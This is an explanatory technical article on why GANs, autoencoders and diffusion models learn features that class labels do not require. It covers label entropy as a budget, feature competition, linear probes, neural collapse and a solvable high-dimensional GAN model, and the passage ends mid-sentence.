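# Why GANs and autoencoders learn features that class labels do not require

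## Features, class labels and training without labels

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output by passing it through layers of simple units. Each unit computes a number, called its activation, from the input. Any such number is a feature, and so is the projection of many units' activations onto a single direction. The network learns its features during training, as an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce some measure of error, so nobody writes them by hand.

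In the most familiar kind of training, the error comes from class labels, the categories that people assign to examples. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) and autoencoders train without these labels. A GAN pairs a generator, which makes artificial samples, with a discriminator, which learns to tell those samples from real data. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an internal code. Both kinds of network still learn features. Some of these features predict classes that were not used in training, while others are unrelated to any class of interest.

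In *On the Limits of Learning Representations with Label-Based Supervision*, Song, Stewart and colleagues (2017) built images that contain two handwritten digits side by side. Both digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel digit images, and the label names only the left one. An image with a 3 on the left and an 8 on the right therefore has the label 3. In one version of the experiment, they picked the two digits independently at random, so the right digit, which fills half the image, has no bearing on the label.

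### Measuring information in bits

The entropy of a variable $Y$, $H(Y) = \mathbb{E}[-\log_2 p(Y)]$, measures uncertainty about its value. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and the label of the left digit, which has ten equally likely values, has $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits.

Mutual information is the amount by which a feature $F$ lowers uncertainty about the label $Y$: $I(Y;F) = H(Y) - H(Y|F)$. A feature that signals whether the left digit is even or odd cuts ten candidates to five. This lowers the uncertainty from $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits to $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits, so the feature carries 1 bit about the label.

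Conditional mutual information measures how much a feature $F$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ when another feature $G$ is already known: $I(Y;F|G) = H(Y|G) - H(Y|F,G)$. For example, a feature that signals whether the left digit is 5 or more carries 1 bit by itself. It adds only about 0.97 bits after the even-or-odd feature, because the five remaining candidates split three to two instead of evenly. A second copy of the even-or-odd feature would add nothing, although it also carries 1 bit by itself.

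Song and colleagues use this quantity to define the signal of a feature, which is the information that a new feature $f_k$ adds about the training target $Y$ when the network has already learned $k-1$ others:

$$\text{signal}(f_k) = I(Y; f_k \mid f_1, \dots, f_{k-1}).$$

They propose it as a measure of how easy the feature is to learn. That link between information and learning is an assumption about training that needs experimental support. The definition does not depend on that assumption.

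### Three things "label-independent" can mean

A feature may be called independent of the labels because the network learned it in training that used no class labels. Such a feature is label-free, whatever it represents. For example, an autoencoder could develop a unit that responds only to a 3 on the left. That unit would be label-free even though its response is enough to determine whether the label is 3.

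The phrase may also mean that the feature is redundant, adding no information about the label once other features are available. In the notation above, its signal is zero. Or it may mean that the feature is label-independent in the strict sense of statistical independence, $I(Y;F) = 0$, and carries no information about the label even on its own.

Redundancy and independence are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other. Suppose the right digit always matches the left one (Song and colleagues varied how often it did). The right digit then carries all 3.32 bits of the left label, so it is fully dependent on that label, but it adds nothing for a network that already reads the left digit perfectly. Now suppose instead that the two digits are chosen independently at random and the label is whether their sum is even. Whether the right digit is odd carries no information about this label on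 its own, because the left digit is odd half the time whatever the right one is. But for a network that already detects whether the left digit is odd, this feature provides the one bit needed to determine the label.

Both properties depend on the feature and the label together. When the two digits are chosen separately, a feature that identifies the right digit carries 0 bits about the left label and 3.32 bits about the right label. Only the choice of label differs between the two cases. Calling a feature "irrelevant to the class" is therefore incomplete without specifying which class, and features that seem irrelevant under one labelling of a dataset can fully determine the label under another. Whether a feature is label-free, by contrast, depends on how the network was trained, not on which label an investigator later considers.

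### What each network receives, and which error training reduces

A classifier receives an image $x$ and outputs a probability for each possible label. Training reduces the cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label $y$:

$$L_{\text{class}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. In bits, an image costs 1 if the correct digit gets a probability of 0.5, and about 0.15 if it gets 0.9. All 1,568 pixels of the two-digit image enter the network. The error depends on one number, the probability given to the left digit, and features of the right digit can lower it only if they help to predict the left one.

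An autoencoder has no separate target. Its encoder $f$ maps an image of $d$ numbers to a code of $k$ numbers, its decoder $g$ maps the code back to an image, and training reduces the squared difference between what went in and what came out. Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data*, write the objective for $N$ examples as

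$$\min_{f,g} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_i - g(f(x_i)) \rVert^2 .$$

In an autoencoder, a smudged 8 on the right adds as much to the reconstruction error as an equally smudged 3 on the left. To stop the network from simply copying its input, designers usually add a bottleneck, a code with far fewer numbers than the image. A sparse autoencoder instead limits how many entries of the code are active at once. A bottleneck doesn't guarantee a useful code, however. Lu (2026) points out in a textbook that an encoder of unlimited power could number the training examples from 1 to $N$, and a matching decoder could turn each number back into its example. The reconstruction would be perfect, but the code would be a single number with no useful structure. The features of a real autoencoder therefore depend on what its encoder and decoder can compute as well as on the objective.

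When the encoder and decoder are both linear, the problem has an exact solution. The best code keeps the same subspace of the data as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variance, and so on. Esser and colleagues give a two-dimensional example with two equally common classes, centred at $-1$ and $+1$ on the first axis. Within each class the variance is 1 along the first axis and 3 along the second, and the second axis does not distinguish the classes. Over the whole dataset the variance along the first axis is 2, of which 1 comes from the gap between the centres. An autoencoder with a one-number code keeps the second axis, because dropping it would give an average squared error of 3, while dropping the first gives only 2. The learned feature therefore carries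 no information about the class, and the autoencoder discards the coordinate that a classifier would need.

A GAN does have labels of a sort, though no person assigns them. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up the training as a contest over one quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right].$$

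The generator $G$ receives a list of random numbers $z$ and outputs an image. The discriminator $D$ receives a real or generated image and outputs the probability that it is real. The training procedure supplies the image, so the correct answer is available without labelling. Training corrects the discriminator for wrong answers and the generator for images that the discriminator classifies as generated. The generator never receives a real image, so all its information about the data comes through the discriminator. Training alternates between the two networks. Early on, the generator usually maximises a modified objective, $\log D(G(z))$, because the original objective gives it almost no gradient while its images are still easy to distinguish from real ones.

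For a fixed generator, Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)},$$

where $p_g$ is the distribution of generated images. Imagine a generator that draws flawless two-digit images but always puts a 1 on the right. Among real images only one in ten has a 1 there. The best discriminator would give an image with a 1 on the right a probability of $0.1/(0.1+1) \approx 0.09$ of being real, and any other image a probability of 1. The right digit, worthless for predicting the left label, nearly settles the question of real or generated. If the generator goes on to match the data exactly, $D^*$ equals ½ for every image and no feature can separate the two sources any longer.

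Both networks in a GAN have features. The discriminator's features are functions of an image, like a classifier's. The generator's features are functions of the random input $z$, and they describe the image the network will produce.

### Denoising autoencoders and diffusion models

Copying can also be made useless by damaging the input. Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues (2008), in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders*, set a random fraction of each image's pixels to zero and trained the network to restore the undamaged original. If $\tilde{x}$ is the damaged copy and $L$ measures the difference between two images, the objective becomes

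$$\min_{f,g} \; \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(x,\, g(f(\tilde{x}))\big)\right].$$

Removing a quarter of the two-digit image's 1,568 pixels leaves 392 blank. To fill a gap in the 8, the network has to use the way pixels in an 8 depend on one another, and the 3 next to it doesn't help. Copying the input no longer solves the task, so the code need not be smaller than the image. Vincent and colleagues also show that reducing the reconstruction error raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the clean image and the code. Training therefore encourages the code to keep information about the whole image, whereas a classifier is trained to predict the label.

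A diffusion model extends the same task to many levels of noise. As Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe it, a fixed process turns data into noise by small steps, and the model learns to run the process backwards, so that it can start from pure noise and arrive at a new image. In the version by Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, which used 1,000 steps, the noisy image at step $t$ is

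$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon ,$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image, $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$, and training reduces the squared error of its guess at the noise:

$$L_{\text{simple}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2\right].$$

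Predicting the noise in a noisy image is equivalent to predicting the clean image, because either can be calculated from the other. Let $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$, and take a pixel with a clean value of 0.5 and a noise value of 1. The noisy value is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1$. If a network correctly predicts a noise value of 1, the clean value must be $(1 - 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5$.

What a network is trained to predict still matters when its size is limited. In *Back to Basics*, Li and He (2025) embedded two-dimensional data in a 512-dimensional space and trained a network with layers only 256 units wide. The network generated reasonable samples when it predicted clean data but failed badly when it predicted noise. Noise spreads over all 512 dimensions, so a network that predicts it has to preserve information about all of them. A network that predicts clean data can discard everything outside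 the two dimensions that contain the data.

Some diffusion models use labels too. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deconstructing Denoising Diffusion Models for Self-Supervised Learning* that high-quality models often receive the class label as an extra input. The model they started from also relied on labels indirectly. It worked on compressed images, and the compressor was trained using a classifier that had itself been trained with labels from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

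### Reading features with a linear probe

A linear probe tests what a set of features contains. The investigator freezes the trained network, feeds it labelled examples and fits a linear classifier to the features it produces. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the technique as a way to compare a network's layers. If $h$ is the list of features, the probe computes

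$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b)$$

and learns only the weights $W$ and offsets $b$, with $g$ a fixed function that turns scores into probabilities. Song and colleagues used a probe of this kind to read the right digit from 100 features of each of their networks. For ten digits that takes 1,000 weights and 10 offsets, and blind guessing would score 10%. The autoencoder and the GANs, trained without labels, gave the probe much more to work with than a classifier trained on the left label did.

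High probe accuracy shows that information is present in a form that a linear classifier can use, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, notes that features can hold information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent, because it may be encoded nonlinearly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a case in which a nonlinear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes.

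Even untrained networks can score well on probes, because random functions of an image preserve much of its content. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) reports that probes on the features of DINOv3, an image network trained without labels, explained 88% of the variance in object positions. A better-tuned probe on the same architecture with random weights still explained 66%, so most of the apparent success did not require training the network.

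Probes can also reveal when labels have influenced training that was supposed to be unlabelled. Chen and colleagues stopped giving their diffusion model class labels as input, and a probe for ImageNet classes then scored 62.5%. The score fell to 58.4% when they also retrained the compressor without the help of a classifier trained on labels.

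## Why labels limit feature learning and adversarial training need not

A classifier learns to predict labels, and a label holds a fixed amount of information. Each feature that helps predict the label leaves less new information about it for the next feature to add. Song and colleagues argue that labels therefore limit how many features a network can learn, and that a GAN can avoid this limit.

### The entropy of the label as a budget

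Suppose a network learns its features one at a time. By the chain rule for mutual information, the signals add up to the information that all the features together carry about the label:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{signal}(f_i) = I(Y; f_1,\dots,f_k) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid f_1,\dots,f_k) \le H(Y).$$

The inequality holds because the uncertainty left at the end cannot be negative. The smallest of $k$ numbers cannot exceed their average, so

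$$\min_i \, \text{signal}(f_i) \le \frac{H(Y)}{k}.$$

Labels for ten equally common digits have 3.32 bits of entropy. If a classifier learns 100 features, at least one of them has a signal of 0.033 bits or less. A thousand equally common classes would raise the entropy only to 9.97 bits, and the limit on the weakest of 100 features to 0.1 bits. Collecting more images doesn't raise the entropy, because it depends only on how the labels are distributed.

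The signal can be divided far less evenly than the average suggests. A single feature that identifies the left digit uses all 3.32 bits, leaving none for the other 99 features. Which features get the signal depends on the order in which they are learned, but the total stays the same.

The lowest average training error, measured as cross-entropy, that any classifier can reach with features $F$ is $H(Y \mid F)$ bits, so a feature's signal is the amount by which it lowers that minimum. A feature with a signal of 0.033 bits lowers the cross-entropy by at most 0.033 bits per image, while the cross-entropy of blind guessing is 3.32 bits. Song and colleagues assume that such a feature is hard to learn, since it has to stand out from an exponentially large number of useless random features. They call this effect feature competition.

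Gradient starvation is a plausible mechanism behind the assumption. When a classifier trains on cross-entropy, the correction to the right class's score is proportional to one minus the probability the classifier already assigns to that class. If an early feature has raised that probability to 0.99, the correction is only 1% of its maximum, and a second feature that supports the same answer gets almost no training. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) cites gradient starvation as one of several established accounts of how learning one predictive feature can inhibit learning another.

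### Making the left digit unreliable

Song and colleagues tested the link between signal and learning on their two-digit images. They gave each half of the image its own small network, joined the two outputs and trained the whole model on the left digit's label. In some images they replaced the left digit with noise, and in some they made the right digit match the left one. Then they measured how well a linear probe could read the right digit.

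If noise destroys the left digit in some images, the right digit gains some signal. Suppose the two digits always match and the left one is intact in 90% of images. The right digit adds nothing in those images and all 3.32 bits in the remaining 10%, so its signal is 0.33 bits. If the left digit is intact in only half the images, the signal rises to 1.66 bits, even though the relation between the right digit and the label hasn't changed.

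For any fixed rate of matching, the probe identified the right-hand digit less accurately as the left-hand digit became more reliable. Across all settings, accuracy and calculated signal had a correlation of 0.92. This is good evidence that a network learns a feature less well when another feature already predicts the label. But both features were handwritten digits, about equally hard to recognise, so the experiment could not show what happens when one feature is harder to learn than the other.

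### How the generator restores the signal

The discriminator's label, real or generated, holds 1 bit when the two kinds of image are equally common, less than a third of what the digit label holds. If the generator never changed, this label would limit feature learning more than the digit label does, because 100 features would have to share 1 bit and the weakest could have at most 0.01 bits.

In a GAN, however, the generator does change. Let $y$ be the real-or-generated label, and suppose the generator has matched the real data on the first $k-1$ features so well that the discriminator can only guess from them. The uncertainty is then back at its maximum, $H(y \mid f_1,\dots,f_{k-1}) = 1$, and the signal of the next feature is

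$$I(y; f_k \mid f_1,\dots,f_{k-1}) = 1 - H(y \mid f_1,\dots,f_k) \ge 1 - H(y \mid f_k).$$

The last step holds because knowing more features never increases the average uncertainty. The right-hand side contains only the new feature, so what the discriminator has already learned does not lower this minimum.

If a feature is present in 50% of real images and 10% of generated ones, it appears in 30% of an equal mixture. Five out of six images with the feature are real, which leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty. Of the 70% without it, about 36% are real, which leaves 0.94 bits. The average is $0.3 \times 0.65 + 0.7 \times 0.94 \approx 0.85$ bits, so the feature has a signal of at least 0.15 bits.

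Once the discriminator uses this feature, training the generator raises the feature's frequency in generated samples towards 50%. At 50%, the feature no longer separates the two sources, and the label again has a full bit of uncertainty that the next mismatch can reduce. A hundred such rounds would supply about 15 bits in total, although the label never holds more than one bit at a time. Adversarial training therefore gets past the label's limit through a sequence of different tasks, each of which can supply only a small amount of information.

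The figure is larger for the flawless generator described earlier, which always draws a 1 on the right. In that case, the right digit provides 0.76 of the 1 bit in the real-or-generated label.

The guaranteed minimum can also understate the signal. Suppose the two digits always match in real images, while a generator draws each digit with the right frequency but pairs them at random. The right digit alone then has the same distribution in both sources, so the guaranteed minimum is zero. But it still adds 0.76 bits for a discriminator that already uses the left digit, because every real pair matches and only a tenth of the generated pairs do. The generator therefore has to match the features jointly, not just separately, to put the discriminator back at chance.

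All of this depends on the discriminator finding the mismatch. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) reports that enlarging the discriminator improved results notably more than enlarging the generator did, and suggests this is because the generator relies on the discriminator's feedback.

### Discriminators that run ahead or forget

Song and colleagues point out in an appendix that competition returns when the discriminator learns features faster than the generator can match them. Suppose the discriminator already uses the right digit to identify images from the generator that always draws a 1. That leaves only 0.24 bits of uncertainty for all further features to share until the generator improves. If both networks then learn one feature at a time, the generator doesn't catch up in one step. Song and colleagues suggest monitoring the two networks' losses to keep them balanced, but they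 don't recommend training a network more whenever its loss crosses a fixed threshold.

In practice the discriminator seems to be ahead most of the time. In *Improving GAN Equilibrium by Raising Spatial Awareness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021) tracked the scores that the discriminator of StyleGAN2, a widely used image GAN, gave to real and generated cat pictures. Throughout training, even the lowest score for a real image was higher than the highest score for a generated one, so the discriminator was nowhere near chance. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) describes a related failure in experiments on handwritten digits and faces. When a trained discriminator was frozen and the generator kept training against it, the images became much worse. At an equilibrium they should have kept their quality.

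The appendix's reasoning implies that StyleGAN2's discriminator should suffer badly from feature competition, but it still learned structured features. Wang and colleagues found that, in its deeper layers, the regions that contributed most to the score were recognisable content such as the cat's face. The theorem gives a condition under which old features cannot crowd out new ones, but learning doesn't necessarily stop when that condition fails. A generator that only partly catches up may still change the task enough to make new features useful.

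A discriminator that really is at chance may not keep the features it has learned. Chen, Lucic and colleagues (2018) note in *Self-Supervised GANs via Auxiliary Rotation Loss* that against a perfect generator, the discriminator's best output is always ½, which requires no features. Song and colleagues' calculation covers the signal for learning a new feature but has no term for keeping an old one, and a feature stops helping the discriminator once the generator has matched it.

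Chen and colleagues saw this kind of forgetting in training. Every 100,000 steps, they fitted a linear classifier for ImageNet classes to the discriminator's final layer. Accuracy rose, then fell after 500,000 steps. In a simpler test, they trained a classifier to recognise each of ten classes in turn, with 1,000 steps per class. When the cycle restarted, accuracy was no better than the first time. They could prevent the forgetting in the GAN by also training the discriminator to detect whether a real image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. That task stays the same however good the generator becomes, so the features learned for it remain useful.

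### Four networks and the right digit

In their second experiment, Song and colleagues chose the two digits independently and left both intact, so the right digit gave no information about the left one. They trained a convolutional classifier to label the left digit, along with an autoencoder, a GAN and a Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator outputs an unrestricted score instead of a probability. All four computed their features with the same convolutional architecture. The accuracies below are for predicting the right digit from 100 of those features.

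| Network | Untrained weights | After training | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier of the left digit | 84.31% | 67.93% | −16.38 points |
| Autoencoder | 82.18% | 89.95% | +7.77 points |
| GAN | 82.27% | 90.38% | +8.11 points |
| Wasserstein GAN | 84.97% | 91.37% | +6.40 points |

The trained GAN beats the trained classifier by more than 22 points, mostly because training worsened the classifier's features of the right digit. Training the GAN added about 8 points to what random weights already provided, while training the classifier on the left label removed twice as much. A signal of zero explains why the classifier wouldn't improve its features of the right digit, but not why those features got worse. Presumably the weights that happened to preserve the right digit changed as the network adapted to the left one, since the error didn't penalize losing information about the right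 digit.

The theorem also doesn't explain the autoencoder's result, since an autoencoder has no real-or-generated label and no generator to renew its task. One could apply the budget argument to it by treating the whole image as the target. The budget would then be much larger than a classifier's, because the identities of two independent digits alone amount to 6.64 bits, and their exact shapes to far more. But an autoencoder minimises squared error in pixels, not uncertainty in bits. The two can be very different, as when the linear autoencoder kept the high-variance axis and dropped the one that separated the classes. The proof also doesn't fully cover the Wasserstein GAN, because its discriminator doesn't estimate the probability that an image is real.

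MNIST digits are so simple that random features reach 82 to 85% accuracy, which leaves little room for learned features to do better. Song and colleagues report one accuracy per network and no spread over repeated runs, so the 1.4-point difference between the autoencoder and the Wasserstein GAN may be noise. They also acknowledged that in 2017 the features that transferred best to new tasks came from supervised training, so the limited signal in labels had evidently not stopped classifiers from learning many useful features.

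### Signal and ease of learning

The argument depends on the assumption that networks more easily learn features with more signal. This assumption held only partly in later experiments that varied difficulty as well as information.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on pictures of coloured, textured shapes. When shape and colour each fully determined the label, the trained networks represented colour much better than shape. When shape and texture each did, the networks represented shape better. Some of the less well represented features became harder to read than in an untrained network. This agrees with feature competition and with the classifier's loss of the right digit. But signal alone cannot predict which feature will be represented better, because either would have the full signal if the network learned it first. The better represented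 feature was the one that a linear probe could read better before training.

They then used strings of 32 binary digits to compare an easy feature with a hard one. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature from its half of the string. The hard one required a parity calculation, in which no digit reveals anything by itself. The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. When the easy one agreed 80% of the time, the network relied mainly on the easy one, even though the hard one carried more information about the label. For balanced labels, 90% agreement provides 0.53 bits and 80% provides 0.28. If the two features make their errors independently, the hard one would still add about 0.36 bits after the network had learned the easy one.

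*Sometimes less is more* (2026) splits signal into two properties. A feature's predictivity is its correlation with the label, and its availability is how easily a model can extract and use it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) shows how strongly availability can matter when the label depends on whether two binary inputs differ, a rule that no linear function can express. Earlier work had proved that a two-layer network can learn this rule from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of inputs. The newer paper proves that this many examples are not enough once a simple linear feature also correlates with the label.

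The amount of data therefore matters, even though it doesn't appear in Song and colleagues' bound. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the labels. A predictor $p$ has a fixed cost $L(p)$, the number of bits needed to describe it, and a cost $D(p)$ for each example, the extra bits its imperfect predictions require. Training on $N$ examples should favour the predictor with the lowest

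$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p).$$

A complex predictor is preferred to a simple one when the bits it saves per example, multiplied by $N$, exceed the extra bits needed to describe it. Suppose a feature saves 0.033 bits per image, the most that the weakest of 100 features can save on ten digits, and takes 1,000 extra bits to describe. Including it becomes worthwhile after about 30,000 images. On this account, a feature with a weak signal takes a lot of data to learn, and only a feature with a signal of exactly zero can't be learned from any amount of data.

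Marty and colleagues tested the rule on digit images with three clues to the label: the digit's shape, its colour, and a small watermark drawn from a bank of random patterns. Where colour was the simple clue, networks trained on few images used colour, and networks trained on more images used shape. Where watermarks were the most predictive clue, networks switched from shape to watermarks once they had enough data, and a larger bank of patterns delayed the switch. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the researchers estimated how hard each feature was to learn by measuring how quickly a network learned it with the other clues shuffled, so the theory predicts which feature a network will use from how hard each is to learn alone, but doesn't explain why some are harder.

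A network sometimes learns a feature even when it carries no information about the label. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, analysed a two-class problem in which some features determine the label and the rest, the background, are independent of it. They proved that a two-layer network of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative, learns the background features along with the predictive ones. A unit that responds mainly to one class receives most of its updates from images of that class. Those images also contain background features, whose average value is positive, so the unit's weights grow in the background directions too. In a linear network, the updates from the two classes cancel in those directions, so the network does not learn the background features.

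Competition also depends on the training method. Shah and colleagues devised a test in 2020 in which each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. One class pairs a 0 with a car and the other pairs a 1 with a truck, so either half alone determines the label. Every network they trained relied entirely on the digit, and larger networks, regularisation, adversarial training and combining several networks did not change that. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that treats the leading components of a network's spectrum as its most important features, and reports that this method finds networks that use the photograph. A redundant feature that gets no signal from the labels can therefore still be learned, though it may be unlikely to appear in ordinary training.

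### Neural collapse and the information that survives it

If a classifier trains long enough, its last layer can lose almost everything except the label. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) documented this in networks that had already stopped making errors on their training images. The features of images with the same label move towards a single point, the mean of their class. The usual measure compares the variation within classes, $\Sigma_W$, with the variation between the means of the $C$ classes, $\Sigma_B$:

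$$\text{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where $\dagger$ marks a pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse of a matrix that may not have one. The value falls towards zero as the classes contract. In a fully collapsed classifier of the left digit, every training image labelled 3 would produce the same features, whatever digit stood on the right. The last layer would carry 3.32 bits about those images, exactly the entropy of the label.

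Ordinary training does not always lead to collapse. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of it on two image datasets and two text datasets within the standard number of training steps.

Where collapse does occur, more collapsed layers tend to be less useful for other tasks. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compared two layers of networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. In one network, a late layer with an $\text{NC}_1$ of 0.088 had an average error of 84% on eight other datasets, while an earlier, less collapsed layer with an $\text{NC}_1$ of 3.8 had an average error of 57%. But collapse can't be the whole explanation, because the earlier layer of a second network was more collapsed than the first network's earlier layer, with an $\text{NC}_1$ of 2.2, and still had a lower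 error of 42%.

A nearly collapsed layer can also hold more information than its position in the table of errors suggests. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs. They trained a network on the five merged labels until its features formed five tight clusters. Each cluster contained two smaller ones, which corresponded to the original classes. The researchers labelled the images by these smaller clusters, without using the original labels, and trained a linear classifier on these labels. It recognised the ten original classes with 93% accuracy on new images.

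Under the merged label, the difference between an airplane and a dog has no signal. But a network can hardly recognise "airplane or dog" without features that detect each of them, and those features do have signal. Scene classifiers similarly develop detectors for unlabelled objects, because a bed is evidence that a room is a bedroom. By contrast, no feature of the right digit in Song and colleagues' images helped to identify the left one.

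Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, formalizes this distinction. The data and the training loss determine the least information that a network needs for optimal predictions. A network whose features contain that minimum can keep any amount of extra information without predicting worse. How much it keeps depends on other factors, including layer width.

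Sevetlidis took networks already trained on ImageNet and trained them further to identify 40 biological families from photographs, then used linear probes to test how well their features distinguished the 277 species within those families. Probe accuracy on species was 46.2% before the family training. Afterwards it was 42.9% for a layer of 512 units and 31.5% for a layer of 64. Both networks learned from the same labels, whose entropy was at most 5.32 bits, and both still identified families well, but the narrower one lost more than four times as much accuracy on species.

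## Which features adversarial training selects

A discriminator can use any difference between real and generated data, so the information argument doesn't determine which difference it will find first or which it may never find. In *A Solvable High-Dimensional Model of GAN*, Wang, Hu and Lu (2018) answered both questions for a GAN simple enough to analyse exactly. In their model, both answers depend on how strongly a feature varies compared with the noise.

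### A GAN with an exact solution

Each real example is a list of $n$ numbers,

$$y = Uc + \sqrt{\eta}\,a .$$

The columns of $U$ are the true features, which are $d$ orthogonal unit vectors. The random entries of $c$ set how much of each feature an example contains, and the variance of the $\ell$-th entry, $\Lambda_\ell$, is the strength of feature $\ell$. Gaussian noise $a$, with variance $\eta$, affects all $n$ coordinates.

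The generator has the same form, $\tilde y = V\tilde c + \sqrt{\eta}\,\tilde a$. It draws $\tilde c$ and $\tilde a$ from fixed distributions, and training changes only $V$. If the columns of $V$ match those of $U$, the generator has learned every feature.

The discriminator has a single direction $w$ of length 1 and looks only at the projection $y^\top w$. In the version that Wang and colleagues analyse most closely, the two networks compete over

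$$\min_V \max_w \; \mathbb{E}\left[(y^\top w)^2 - (\tilde y^\top w)^2\right].$$

Training turns $w$ towards directions in which real data vary more than generated data. It also turns the columns of $V$ towards $w$, which adds the missing variation to the generated data. Each step uses one new real example. Even the best possible estimator can't recover the true directions perfectly from a number of examples proportional to $n$.

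### Why the overlaps are predictable

Wang and colleagues follow the overlaps between directions instead of the individual weights:

$$P = U^\top V, \qquad q = U^\top w, \qquad r = V^\top w .$$

Because all the columns have length 1, these are cosines. The discriminator points exactly along the first true feature when $q_1 = 1$ and is at right angles to it when $q_1 = 0$. $P_{11}$ is the cosine between the first true feature and the generator's first column, and the entries of $r$ are the cosines between the discriminator and the generator's columns. A fourth set, $S = V^\top V$, contains the overlaps among the generator's own columns.

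With two features in $n = 5{,}000$ dimensions, $V$ and $w$ contain 15,000 weights, but nine overlaps are enough to describe the state of training. Each step moves an overlap by roughly $1/n$, partly systematically and partly at random. Over $n$ steps, the systematic parts add up to a visible change, while the random parts mostly cancel and leave an error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.014. Wang and colleagues prove that as $n$ grows, the overlaps converge to the solution of an ordinary differential equation. The individual weights stay random however large $n$ is.

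Early in training, when all overlaps are small, the equation for the discriminator reduces to

$$\frac{dq_\ell}{dt} \approx \tau\left(\Lambda_\ell - \tau\eta^2\right) q_\ell ,$$

where $\tau$ is the discriminator's learning rate and one unit of time is $n$ steps. The first term is the pull of the feature. The second is the cost of noise: every update adds a random component to $w$, and rescaling $w$ to length 1 then shrinks the part that points along the feature. The noise variance appears squared because the update multiplies $y$ by $y^\top w$, and both contain noise. A feature therefore has to be stronger than $\tau\eta^2$ for the discriminator to find it.

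### Two features in four stages

Wang and colleagues ran the model with two features of strengths 5 and 3, a noise variance of 2, and learning rates of 0.2 for the discriminator and 0.04 for the generator. Both features are above the threshold of $0.2 \times 2^2 = 0.8$. The discriminator's overlap with the stronger feature initially grows at a rate of $0.2 \times (5 - 0.8) = 0.84$, and its overlap with the weaker one grows at 0.44.

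In the first stage, the discriminator turns towards the stronger feature and $q_1$ rises quickly. The generator has hardly moved, because its learning rate is five times smaller. In the second stage, one of the generator's columns turns towards the same feature. As the generated data begin to vary along it as much as the real data do, the feature stops helping the discriminator tell the two apart, and $q_1$ falls.

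The third stage begins when $q_1$ is close to zero. The weaker feature is the main remaining difference between real and generated data, so the discriminator begins to align with it and $q_2$ rises. In the fourth stage the generator copies this feature too, and $q_2$ falls to zero. The simulated overlaps followed the predicted curves closely throughout.

Song and colleagues described this renewal of the discriminator's task in terms of information, but here it can be followed step by step. The discriminator also has to forget the first feature to find the second, because a single direction of length 1 can't point fully along two features at right angles.

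The generator's copies aren't perfect. Wang and colleagues calculate that when the generator's strengths match the real ones, training that starts with small overlaps ends with a cosine of

$$p_\ell^* = \frac{\sqrt{(\Lambda_\ell - \tau\eta^2)(\Lambda_\ell + \tau\eta^2 - \alpha\Lambda_\ell)}}{\Lambda_\ell},$$

where $\alpha$ is the generator's learning rate divided by the discriminator's. For this run the formula gives 0.90 for the stronger feature and 0.88 for the weaker one, so each learned direction is still 26 to 28 degrees away from the true one. The error vanishes only if the discriminator learns very slowly and the generator learns far more slowly still.

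### The range of strengths a GAN can learn

Wang and colleagues also give a condition under which perfect recovery of all the features is stable against small disturbances and complete failure is unstable:

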